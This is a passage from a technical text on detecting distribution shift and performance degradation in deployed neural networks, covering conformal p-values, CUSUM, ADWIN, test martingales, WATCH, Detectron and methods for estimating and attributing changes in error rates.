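The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adapts the threshold to the batch to keep the expected share of alarms that are false within a target α. In a batch of m inputs, a p-value threshold of t would produce at most about mt false alarms. If the monitor raises k alarms, the share that are false is therefore at most about mt/k. To keep this share within α, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Suppose α is 20% and the four smallest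 p-values among ten images are 0.004, 0.011, 0.035 and 0.09, with the rest above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, so the procedure flags three images. A Bonferroni correction would use the limit of 0.02 for every image and flag two.

The usual proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent. If the set happens to contain few high scores, every new input looks more unusual. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α times the share of normal inputs in the batch. This holds because the p-values have a property called positive regression dependence, which means, loosely, that a larger p-value for one normal input makes larger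 p-values for the others more likely.

A version of the procedure was tested on seven datasets, with an isolation forest as the detector and a target of at most 20% of alarms being false. One input in ten was an anomaly, far more than most monitors would receive. On credit card transactions, an average of 19% of alarms were false, and the procedure found 68% of the frauds. On mammogram measurements, 19% of alarms were also false, but the procedure found only 18% of the anomalies, and on one image dataset it found none.

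Rare anomalies are also hard to flag because a conformal p-value based on n calibration inputs is never smaller than 1/(n + 1). If a batch of 1,000 inputs contains a single anomaly and the target is 10%, the anomaly needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged on its own, which takes at least 9,999 calibration inputs. With only 999, the procedure can't flag anything until at least ten inputs score higher than the whole calibration set.

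Many alarms can be false over the long run even if the false discovery rate in each batch is low. When a batch contains no anomalies, any alarm is false, and a target rate of 10% allows false alarms in up to 10% of such batches. If only 10 of 1,000 batches contain anomalies, false alarms could occur in 99 of the other 990.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. The actual rate for the one set the engineer has may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues use the known result that this rate follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the calibration set grows. With 99 calibration inputs, about 9% of engineers who aim for 5% would get a rate above 8%. With 999 inputs, about 8% would get a rate above 6%.

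Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises small p-values, for example from 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration inputs. This reduces power, so the share of anomalies found fell from 68% to 61% on the credit card data and from 18% to 6% on the mammogram measurements.

The guarantee also holds only on average over normal inputs. Suppose 3% of normal mammograms show breast implants, and these images always have the highest scores. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate will flag every woman with implants, and the guarantee will still hold. A separate calibration set for these women would correct this if it had enough images.

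Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one verdict on a batch, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. But any two conformal p-values have a small correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the calibration set, and over thousands of p-values this dependence adds up and causes too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 20%, which approaches 50% as the batch grows further. They also derive a corrected threshold that keeps the test valid.

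### Repeating a test every day

If a monitor tests each day's inputs at the 5% level, nothing changes, and the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would lower the daily level to 0.17%. But a monitor usually has no set end date, and dividing 5% by an unlimited number of tests gives a daily level of zero.

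One way to set the threshold is to control how often false alarms happen, measured by the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For the daily test it is 20 days. The other way is to limit the probability that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm, however long it runs. This guarantee is much stronger, but it makes detection slower.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, takes the first way. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Let zₜ be the latest value of some feature, in standard deviations above its reference mean. CUSUM updates a running total,

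Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. With k = 0.5, the values 0.2, 1.4, −0.3, 1.8 and 1.1 give totals of 0, 0.9, 0.1, 1.4 and 2.0. Ordinary variation keeps pulling the total back to zero, while a lasting rise makes it climb. A second total with the sign of z reversed detects falls.

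The following averages are for independent, normally distributed values and a monitor that looks only for rises.

| Rule | Inputs until a false alarm | Inputs needed to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | about 340 | 8.4 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | about 930 | 10.4 |
| Any single value above 3 | about 740 | 44 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 cuts the false alarm rate by almost two thirds and delays detection by only two more inputs. The rule based on single values is much slower because it uses only the current value. CUSUM's weakness is that the engineer must know the reference mean and standard deviation and choose a shift size in advance.

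ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent values and compares the stream with its own past. After each new value it considers the ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it reports a change and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, a window of n values and an error level δ, the limit is

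ε = √[(1/2m) ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

With 1,000 values and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.15 if both parts have 500 values, and 0.25 if the newer part has only 100. With 10,000 values in two equal parts, the limit is 0.05. The test can therefore detect a large change soon after it happens, but it needs more data to detect a small one. Many implementations use a tighter limit that accounts for the variance.

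The level δ limits the chance of a false report at each step, so false reports can still accumulate over a long run. ADWIN treats the new values as normal once it has dropped the old ones. This suits a system that retrains itself after each change. If the network is not retrained, the alarm stops even though the inputs still differ from its training data.

### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe it as the capital of someone who starts with 1 and gambles against the null hypothesis. Before each input arrives, the gambler chooses a number e between −2 and 2. The input's p-value p then multiplies the capital by

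1 + e(p − 0.5).

If nothing has changed, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. (The monitor breaks ties between scores at random to make this exact.) The average factor is then 1 for any e, so the bet is fair. When e is negative, small p-values, which come from unusual inputs, increase the capital. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

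The capital after t inputs is the product of the factors:

Mₜ = [1 + e₁(p₁ − 0.5)] × … × [1 + eₜ(pₜ − 0.5)].

Suppose a fault makes every p-value 0.1, and the gambler always chooses e = −1. The capital is 1.4⁸ = 14.8 after eight inputs and 20.7 after nine, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of 20 raises the alarm at the ninth input.

If nothing has changed, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality), so for c = 20 it is at most 5%. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 20. The bets are fair, so the average capital over many such gamblers stays at 1. If a share q of them have reached 20, the average is at least 20q, because the rest cannot have less than 0. So q is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how long they play. The operator can therefore check the capital after every input and the chance of a false alarm stays at most 5%, whereas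 with daily tests at the 5% level it reaches 79% within a month.

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) allows the bet to be any function of p that is never negative and averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1. The gambler can also change the bet in response to earlier p-values, and so learn which kind of change is happening. But according to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale that uses all the information in the inputs almost surely stays constant if the inputs are exchangeable, so it has no power. Betting only on the p-values avoids this problem because they discard some of that information.

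The bet 1 + e(p − 0.5) responds only to changes in the average p-value. If a fault makes some scores much higher and others much lower, the p-values move towards 0 and 1, their average stays near 0.5, and the gambler gains little. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) adds a second bet on how far p lies from 0.5. The method divides the initial capital between the two bets, which preserves the guarantee. The combination detected symmetric changes that an earlier method almost always missed.

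### Growing or fixed reference data

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given the earlier p-values. The classical conformal martingale meets this condition by ranking each new input against a set that includes all earlier inputs. If the inputs are exchangeable, this makes the p-values independent.

The drawback is that inputs from after a shift also enter the comparison set, so they soon look normal. If a new scanner is in use from the first day, the comparison set contains nothing from the old one, so all inputs are exchangeable and the martingale has nothing to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated shifts of this kind in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Even when the shift came slightly later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected one that cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

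A fixed calibration set avoids this contamination but makes the bets unfair. If the set happens to contain too few high scores, new p-values will be too low on average for as long as the monitor runs. Bets that exploit this bias can build up enough wealth to trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed set to monitor classifiers, so it calls its false alarm limit nominal and checks it only by experiment.

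Kuang and Xia correct the odds. The n calibration scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and they work out the exact probability that the next score falls in each gap, given where earlier ones fell:

(1 + number of earlier new scores in the gap) / (n + t), for the t-th input.

With nine calibration scores, the first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the second new score has a 2 in 11 chance of doing the same, because the first result suggests that scores above the calibration maximum are more common than expected. A gambler who bets at these odds has no advantage when nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality applies again. Kuang and Xia also prove that a calibration set of fixed size limits the power of any test that has such a guarantee for every distribution.

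Another approach subtracts a margin from the payoff of each bet, large enough to cover the possible error in the calibration set. At a 95% confidence level, the average p-value may be off by up to about 0.043 with 1,000 calibration inputs, or 0.136 with 100. The bets gain on average only when a shift moves the average p-value by more than this margin, so the method misses very small shifts.

### Shifts that come late

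A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes tends to lose, because the average factor of 1 comes from a few large winnings that offset many losses. With e = −1 and uniform p-values, typical capital falls by about 4.4% per input, to about 0.011 after 100 normal inputs. If a fault then makes every p-value 0.1, capital takes 23 inputs to reach 20, compared with 9 if the fault is present from the start and 144 if it begins after 1,000 normal inputs.

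Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, remedy this by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time and holds their share until then. The gambler who starts just after the shift therefore still has their full share. Later gamblers receive smaller shares because the shares must add up to 1, but the shares shrink slowly enough that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

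One experiment used the uncertainty of an image classifier's outputs as the score and switched from clean photographs to heavily corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the switch, the new monitor needed a median of 51 images to detect the corruption, compared with 245 for an earlier method with a fixed calibration set. Within 100 corrupted images, the new monitor detected 82% of the shifts, while the earlier method detected none.

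If a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay provably has to grow with the time before the shift. It must require stronger evidence as time passes, because a fixed false-alarm probability, such as 5%, has to cover all future days. CUSUM's worst-case delay is the same after ten normal inputs as after a million, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

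The two approaches can also be combined. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure gives a new gambler one unit of capital at every step and raises an alarm when the gamblers' total capital reaches c. Ville's inequality no longer applies because each step adds new capital, but the average run length is still at least c.

### WATCH

Every method described so far treats any change in the scores as a reason for an alarm. A hospital whose patients become slightly younger may not want an alarm if the network is accurate for young patients. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a martingale that adapts to such mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when adaptation fails.

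The score in WATCH is the network's error, for example the absolute difference between a predicted and an actual medical cost. The p-value compares the new error with those in the calibration set, but gives more weight to calibration inputs of a kind that has become more common:

p = Σ wᵢ, summed over the errors at least as large as the new one,

where the sum includes the new input itself, and the weights of all the inputs add up to 1. (WATCH again breaks ties at random.) Each weight is proportional to how much more often inputs like the i-th now occur than before. Suppose the calibration set has 20 young patients and 80 old ones, and the new population is 40% young. Each young patient then counts double, and each old patient counts three quarters. If 16 old patients and no young ones had larger errors than the new patient, the ordinary p-value is about 0.16 and the weighted one about 0.12.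 In practice, WATCH estimates the weights with a domain classifier that it keeps updating.

A second martingale runs alongside the first, using only the inputs and scoring each one by its distance to its nearest neighbours. When this martingale grows large enough, WATCH begins to adapt the weights. Together, the two martingales also suggest a cause.

| Input-only martingale | Main martingale | Suggested cause |
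|---|---|---|
| grows | stays low | mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| grows | raises an alarm | covariate shift too severe to adapt to |
| stays low | raises an alarm | concept shift |

The diagnosis can be wrong. If the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, the second row applies and the concept shift may be missed. A severe covariate shift that the nearest-neighbour score misses would look like a concept shift. An alarm may also come from a poor domain classifier. In a simulation where a straight line could not separate old inputs from new ones, WATCH raised an alarm with a linear classifier but adapted successfully with a neural network. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) had already run several martingales at once to find the causes of shifts in robotics.

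Prinster and colleagues first tested whether WATCH avoids needless alarms. On data from a survey of medical spending, they changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The network's prediction intervals still contained the right answer 90% of the time, as designed. Averaged over 200 runs, an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. With CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH did not raise an alarm for slight changes in brightness that set off the ordinary martingale, but it did when 70% of the images had the most severe change. This result is an average of only five runs.

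They then simulated concept shifts and compared WATCH with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track the prediction intervals' error rate directly. The table shows the average number of inputs between the shift and the alarm. In the first pair of columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the second pair, the average run length is 20,000 inputs, and WATCH uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure.

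| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Error tracking, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rental | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the strict limit, but under the weaker one it had little or no advantage on two of the three datasets. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights help avoid needless alarms but don't make WATCH noticeably faster.

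The main martingale needs the correct answer for every input, because its score is the network's error. A bicycle rental company learns the day's demand the same evening, but a screening service may wait years to learn whether a woman it did not recall had cancer. Without those answers, only the input-only martingale can run, and it cannot distinguish a mild shift from a harmful one.

Prinster and colleagues have also corrected the theory since publication. The original version stated that the weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, as long as the weights are correct. While revising the paper with help from the AI model Claude Opus 5, they found that this was false. They give a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1, in which the third depends on the order of the first two. In this case, a gambler can expect to gain 8.3% on certain bets even though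 the null hypothesis is true. The corrected theorem adds the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Covariate shift with independent inputs meets this condition, so the experiments remain valid.

The false alarm limit is also approximate for WATCH as the team ran it. To save computation, the team kept the calibration set fixed once WATCH started to adapt, which makes the p-values dependent. According to the revised paper, the guarantee then holds only if the calibration errors match their true distribution exactly, which is true only in the limit of unlimited data.

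### Video frames and other correlated inputs

Scores from video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames per second, consecutive frames are almost identical, and so are their scores. If a bird flies past a runway camera and every frame has a p-value of 0.1, the martingale in the earlier example reaches 20 after nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. The nine frames contain little more evidence than one. CUSUM has the same problem, since its run lengths are calculated for independent values.

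In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in forecasting, using models that predict the next 96 values of a series at every step, so the errors of two consecutive forecasts cover 95 of the same values. In simulations without any change, a conformal martingale with a 5% limit raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when the forecasts shared their noise, as they do in reality. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee, as long as the scoring rule stayed fixed. On real data such as weather and electricity use, this reduced the share of series with alarms from about 65% to about 4%, but Han and colleagues claim no guarantee there because real series can depend on their past over longer periods.

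Spacing works for video as well, but it delays detection. If a monitor uses one frame every ten seconds, nine frames take a minute and a half, which is too long for a pilot on final approach. Calibration is also harder with video, because 10,000 frames from ten flights may represent normal conditions little better than ten independent images would.

The engineer can also rank whole recordings instead of frames. They take 99 normal approaches of similar length and note the highest anomaly score in each. On a new approach, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any frame scores above the fifth highest of these 99 peaks. If the new approach is normal and exchangeable with the others, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 5% per approach. This holds even if the frames within an approach depend strongly on one another, and the monitor can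 still react to a single frame. To lower the chance to 0.1%, the engineer would need at least 999 recorded approaches.

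## Does a detected shift mean that the network is doing worse, and why?

Most of the alarms described so far concern the network's inputs. Operators usually care more about its errors, and either can change without the other.

### Same inputs, more errors

Suppose a network grades tissue images that show one of two patterns, and the hospital then adopts a new grading scale.

| Pattern | Share of images, before and after | Network's grade | Correct grade before | Correct grade after |
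|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | mild | mild | mild |
| B | 50% | severe | severe | mild |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the images, the features and the outputs all have the same distribution as before. This is a concept shift, so no comparison of inputs can reveal it. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore requires assuming that such shifts are absent or small.

Large shifts in the inputs can also be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* gives an example with two classes whose centres are four standard deviations apart. One class shrinks from 70% of the inputs to 30%, which almost any two-sample test would detect with a few hundred inputs. Yet the error rate of the best classifier for the old mix rises only from about 2% to 3%. If the centres are only two standard deviations apart, the shift can raise or lower the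 error rate, depending on its direction. A classifier suited to a mix with 25% in the first class has an error rate of 13% on that mix. This rises to 26% if the first class grows to 75%, but falls to 9% if it shrinks to 10%.

People are poor judges of which shifts do harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, moved sideways or crossed by zigzags. Moving the digits looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. They also added fog at three strengths to CIFAR-10 photographs, and only the thickest consistently did significant damage.

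In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tested several shift detectors on chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The images changed detectably, but the classifier's overall performance stayed much the same. In the 2026 mammography studies described earlier, by contrast, a change of machine altered recall rates so much that the threshold had to change too.

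### Models trained to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test for inputs on which the training data no longer determine the answer. Many different networks can fit the same training data. They must largely agree on inputs that resemble the data, but they can differ elsewhere. Detectron therefore trains new networks to classify the training data correctly while disagreeing with the deployed network on the new batch. If they can do both, the deployed network's answers on that batch are partly arbitrary.

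Let f(x) be the deployed network's answer, N the number of classes and ŷ_c the new network's softmax output for class c. The training penalty for each input in the new batch is

−[1/(N − 1)] Σ ln ŷ_c, summed over every class c except f(x).

The penalty is lowest when the new network divides its output evenly among the other classes. Each input in a batch of m has a weight of 1/(m + 1). Disagreeing on all 20 inputs in a batch therefore counts for 20/21 as much as getting one training example right, so the training data take priority.

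Detectron trains up to five networks in turn, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to contradict. The test statistic is the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicts. To find out how large this share gets by chance, Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 batches of held-out reference inputs. It raises an alarm if the new batch's share is larger than those of 95% of the reference batches. A second version averages the outputs of all the networks and measures the entropy of the average, which is high when the output is spread over many classes. It compares the entropies of new and reference inputs with a KS test.

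Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts: from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, between hospitals in the Camelyon17 tissue images, and between countries in records of heart patients. The table shows power, in percent, at the 5% significance level.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | 50 images | Heart, 10 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
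| Detectron, share contradicted | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
| Several ordinary networks, entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 | 9 | 27 |
| KS on softmax outputs | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |

Each figure comes from 100 batches and has a standard error of up to 5 points. The deep kernel did well on CIFAR-10.1, where the test had about 1,000 images, but here it had too few images to learn from.

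All three shifts lowered the classifiers' accuracy. The table therefore shows Detectron's power to detect harmful shifts, but not how often it ignores harmless ones. The deployed network may also be right when a new network contradicts it. In the CIFAR experiment, however, the deployed network was most accurate on the images that no new network contradicted, so contradiction was at least a sign of error.

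Detectron assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. It would miss the new grading scale, because contradicting the network would be just as hard as before. It can also fail with an unsuitable type of model, such as a straight-line classifier, which may be too inflexible for a retrained copy to contradict the original anywhere. The test is slow because it trains hundreds of networks, but each needs only a few rounds of further training, and the engineer can run the reference batches in advance.

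### Falling confidence

A much faster approach is to check how often the network is confident. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, take low entropy as a sign of confidence. Suppose that a of m unlabelled reference images pass some confidence threshold. The true share that passes, called the coverage, may be slightly lower than a/m. The method calculates a lower bound b, the smallest share for which

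Σ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ 1 − δ, summed over j from 0 to a.

The probability that the true coverage is below b is less than δ. With 49,000 reference images, a coverage of 40% and the paper's settings, b is less than one percentage point below the observed share.

The detector stores ten thresholds with their bounds and needs no other reference data. For each new window of images, it calculates how far coverage falls below each bound and runs a t-test on the average shortfall. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of unfamiliar objects, coverage stayed above its bound at the 90% threshold and fell furthest below it at the threshold that about 40% of familiar images pass, so a monitor that only counted very unconfident predictions would have missed this shift.

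The team tested noise, rotation, zoom, unfamiliar objects and images altered to mislead the network. On ResNet50, a common image network, the new method had an AUROC of 95% for telling shifted windows of 50 images from unshifted ones, compared with 87% for KS tests on softmax outputs. With windows of 1,000 images, both reached 100%. With a million reference images, the new method took half a millisecond per window and the KS tests took 97 seconds.

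The t-test's p-values need checking on unshifted windows. A small window's coverage can fall below the bound by chance, because the bound applies to the true coverage. The t-test also treats the ten results for each image as independent, although they are closely related.

Neither the bound nor the t-test measures accuracy. Confidence can fall while the answers stay correct, and the satellite networks described earlier remained overconfident under heavy cloud.

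### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate accuracy from confidence. If a network's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) presents a method that does not require calibrated confidence. It uses labelled reference data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs above the threshold equals the network's accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 90% and 90% of reference images have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 80% of new images are above it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This works as long as the relationship between passing the threshold and being classified correctly stays the same, which it did not under the cloud.

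Importance weighting also uses labelled reference data, but reweights them to match the new inputs, as WATCH does. Suppose a network's error rate is 5% on daytime images and 20% on night images. If night images increase from 10% to 40% of the total, the estimated error rate rises from 6.5% to 11%. The method assumes covariate shift and needs reference examples of every kind of input that now occurs, because reweighting can't account for night images if the reference data contain none.

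These assumptions can fail even when the outside world has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Less active users are more likely to leave. In one simulation, users really became less active. In another, their behaviour stayed the same, but a fault in joining two database tables recorded zero activity for half of the users. In the input data, both changes look like a fall in activity.

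The team estimated the classifier's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the join had failed, because it treated active users with missing records as inactive. A second method used optimal transport, which pairs new inputs with reference inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, and gives the new inputs their partners' labels. This suits a recording fault, and the error was 0.05 for the failed join but 0.41 for the change in behaviour. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming that the F1 score had not changed.

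Leest and colleagues distinguish the two causes using records of the fault, such as a log of failed joins. They reproduce the fault on labelled reference data, then reweight those data to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect. On 12 sets of tabular data with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. The method received the identities of the faults as input. When four faults occurred at once, its errors grew as fewer of them were identified.

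### Tracking errors with labels

Labels remove the need for such assumptions. *Failing Loudly* labels the most unusual images in one batch, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas follow the network's errors over time. Their method calculates an upper bound U₀ on the error rate under normal conditions and a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the increase that the engineer is willing to tolerate. Suppose the network errs on 10% of 1,000 labelled reference images. The simplest formula for a 95% upper bound adds √(ln 20 / 2000), or 3.9 percentage points, so U₀ is 13.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound exceeds 18.9%. Bounds that take the variance of the errors into account are tighter and lead to earlier alarms.

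The lower bound is valid at all times at once, like the martingales of the previous section. If each bound fails with probability at most 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. The guarantee covers any kind of shift, including a new grading scale. It requires independent inputs and an error measure with a fixed range, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The labels may arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

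Averaging the error rate over all inputs since deployment slows the response to late shifts. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 3,333 inputs to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. As with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the guarantee then covers only the average run length.

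### Tracking errors with few labels or none

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. These predictions are often inaccurate, so the method only checks whether each one exceeds a threshold, and flags the input if it does. It uses labelled reference data to choose this threshold together with another that defines a large error. It picks the pair that catches the largest share of large errors while keeping at most 20% of flags false. After deployment, the method counts the flagged inputs.

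Suppose the network makes large errors on 20% of reference inputs. The second model correctly flags 12% of all reference inputs and falsely flags another 3%, for a total of 15%. Later it flags 30% of inputs. If false flags still make up at most 3% of inputs, the network now makes large errors on at least 27%, which is more than the original 20%. A more sensitive version of the test compares the 27% with the 12% that the second model correctly flagged before. Both versions also allow for sampling error.

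The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags do not become more common. New inputs that look difficult but that the network handles correctly would violate this assumption. The new grading scale would not violate it, but the method would miss the harm because errors would increase while the flags stayed the same.

The researchers simulated more than 7,000 shifts on four sets of tabular data, using random forests (averages of many decision trees) as models. They compared each alarm with the result of the same test using the true errors. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A method that used the predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On real shifts, in US census data from other states and years, the first method detected only 48% of the harmful ones, but just 2% of its alarms were false.

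Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid the assumption by adding a few true labels. An auxiliary model, here called the judge, labels all the inputs, and the true labels show how far off the judge is. The estimated error rate is

η × J_unlabelled + (T − η × J_labelled),

where J is the error rate according to the judge on each set of inputs, T is the true error rate on the labelled ones, and η sets how much weight the judge receives. Suppose η is 1 and the judge finds errors on 12% of the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs it finds 11%, but the true rate is 18%. The judge is therefore 7 points too low, and the estimate is 19%.

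The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of the current ones. A screening service, for example, soon learns the diagnosis of women it recalls but not of the others, so using only the recalled women would bias the estimate. A better judge reduces the estimate's random variation. The method chooses η from earlier data, giving a judge more weight when its verdicts vary together with the true errors.

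In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. When noise in CIFAR-10 photographs gradually increased, the average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone, while a method without labels raised none during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone, at step 509 with a small language model as judge, and at step 450 with OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 as judge. These improvements are modest, and Zhang and colleagues set the overall limit on false alarms at 25%, looser than many operators would accept.

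### Dividing the change among its causes

Once an engineer knows that the error rate has risen, Shapley values can divide the rise among its causes. Suppose the error rate was 10% and is now 26%. With the new inputs but the old relation between inputs and labels, it would be 14%. With the old inputs but the new relation, it would be 18%. The share of the inputs is

½ (14 − 10) + ½ (26 − 18) = 6 points,

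and the share of the relation is

½ (18 − 10) + ½ (26 − 14) = 10 points.

Together they account for the whole rise of 16 points. Separately, the two changes would add only 4 + 8 = 12 points. The other 4 points arise because the changes reinforce each other, and the Shapley value splits these points equally between the two changes.

An engineer has to estimate the 14% and 18% rates because neither can be observed directly. The 14% can be estimated by reweighting old labelled data to resemble the new inputs, and the 18% by reweighting new labelled data to resemble the old inputs. This requires labels from both periods and enough overlap between their inputs. Without new labels, the engineer cannot estimate the 18% or measure the 26%, and so cannot calculate the shares.

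"The inputs" may be too broad an answer. Haoran Zhang, Harvineet Singh and Shalmali Joshi divide it further in *"Why did the Model Fail?"*, first presented in 2022 and published in full in 2023. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. If age affects disease, and both disease and the scanner affect the image, the distribution factors as

P(age) P(scanner) P(disease | age) P(image | disease, scanner).

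Each factor is a possible cause that can change while the others stay the same. For a set C of n causes, let v(S) be the error rate when only the causes in S have changed. The Shapley value of cause c is

φ(c) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S of C without c.

Four causes give 16 combinations, and ten give 1,024. The method estimates the error rate for each combination by importance weighting. It needs the correct graph and labelled data from both periods. If the graph omits that one clinic has both older patients and its own scanner, the method can wrongly divide the change in error rate between age and scanner.

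Some alternatives need less causal knowledge. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Feng and colleagues that only requires the engineer to separate the features into two groups, with the second depending on the first. A method by Cai and colleagues requires no grouping, but it only distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

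*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Koebler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for when new labels are missing. The method uses optimal transport to pair new inputs with labelled reference inputs, estimates the change in performance from these pairs, and divides it among the features with Shapley values. It needs no causal graph, but the shift must preserve the labels. A sensor that adds the same amount to every reading meets this condition. The real drop in subscribers' activity did not, and in that case the optimal transport estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.41, so any division of the estimated change among the features would have been misleading too.

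### Explaining a change in predictions

Bewley and colleagues' method, ShapShift, explains why a model's average prediction has changed. It needs no labels, because the predictions are known. It finds subgroups with a decision tree and attributes the change to shifts in their proportions.

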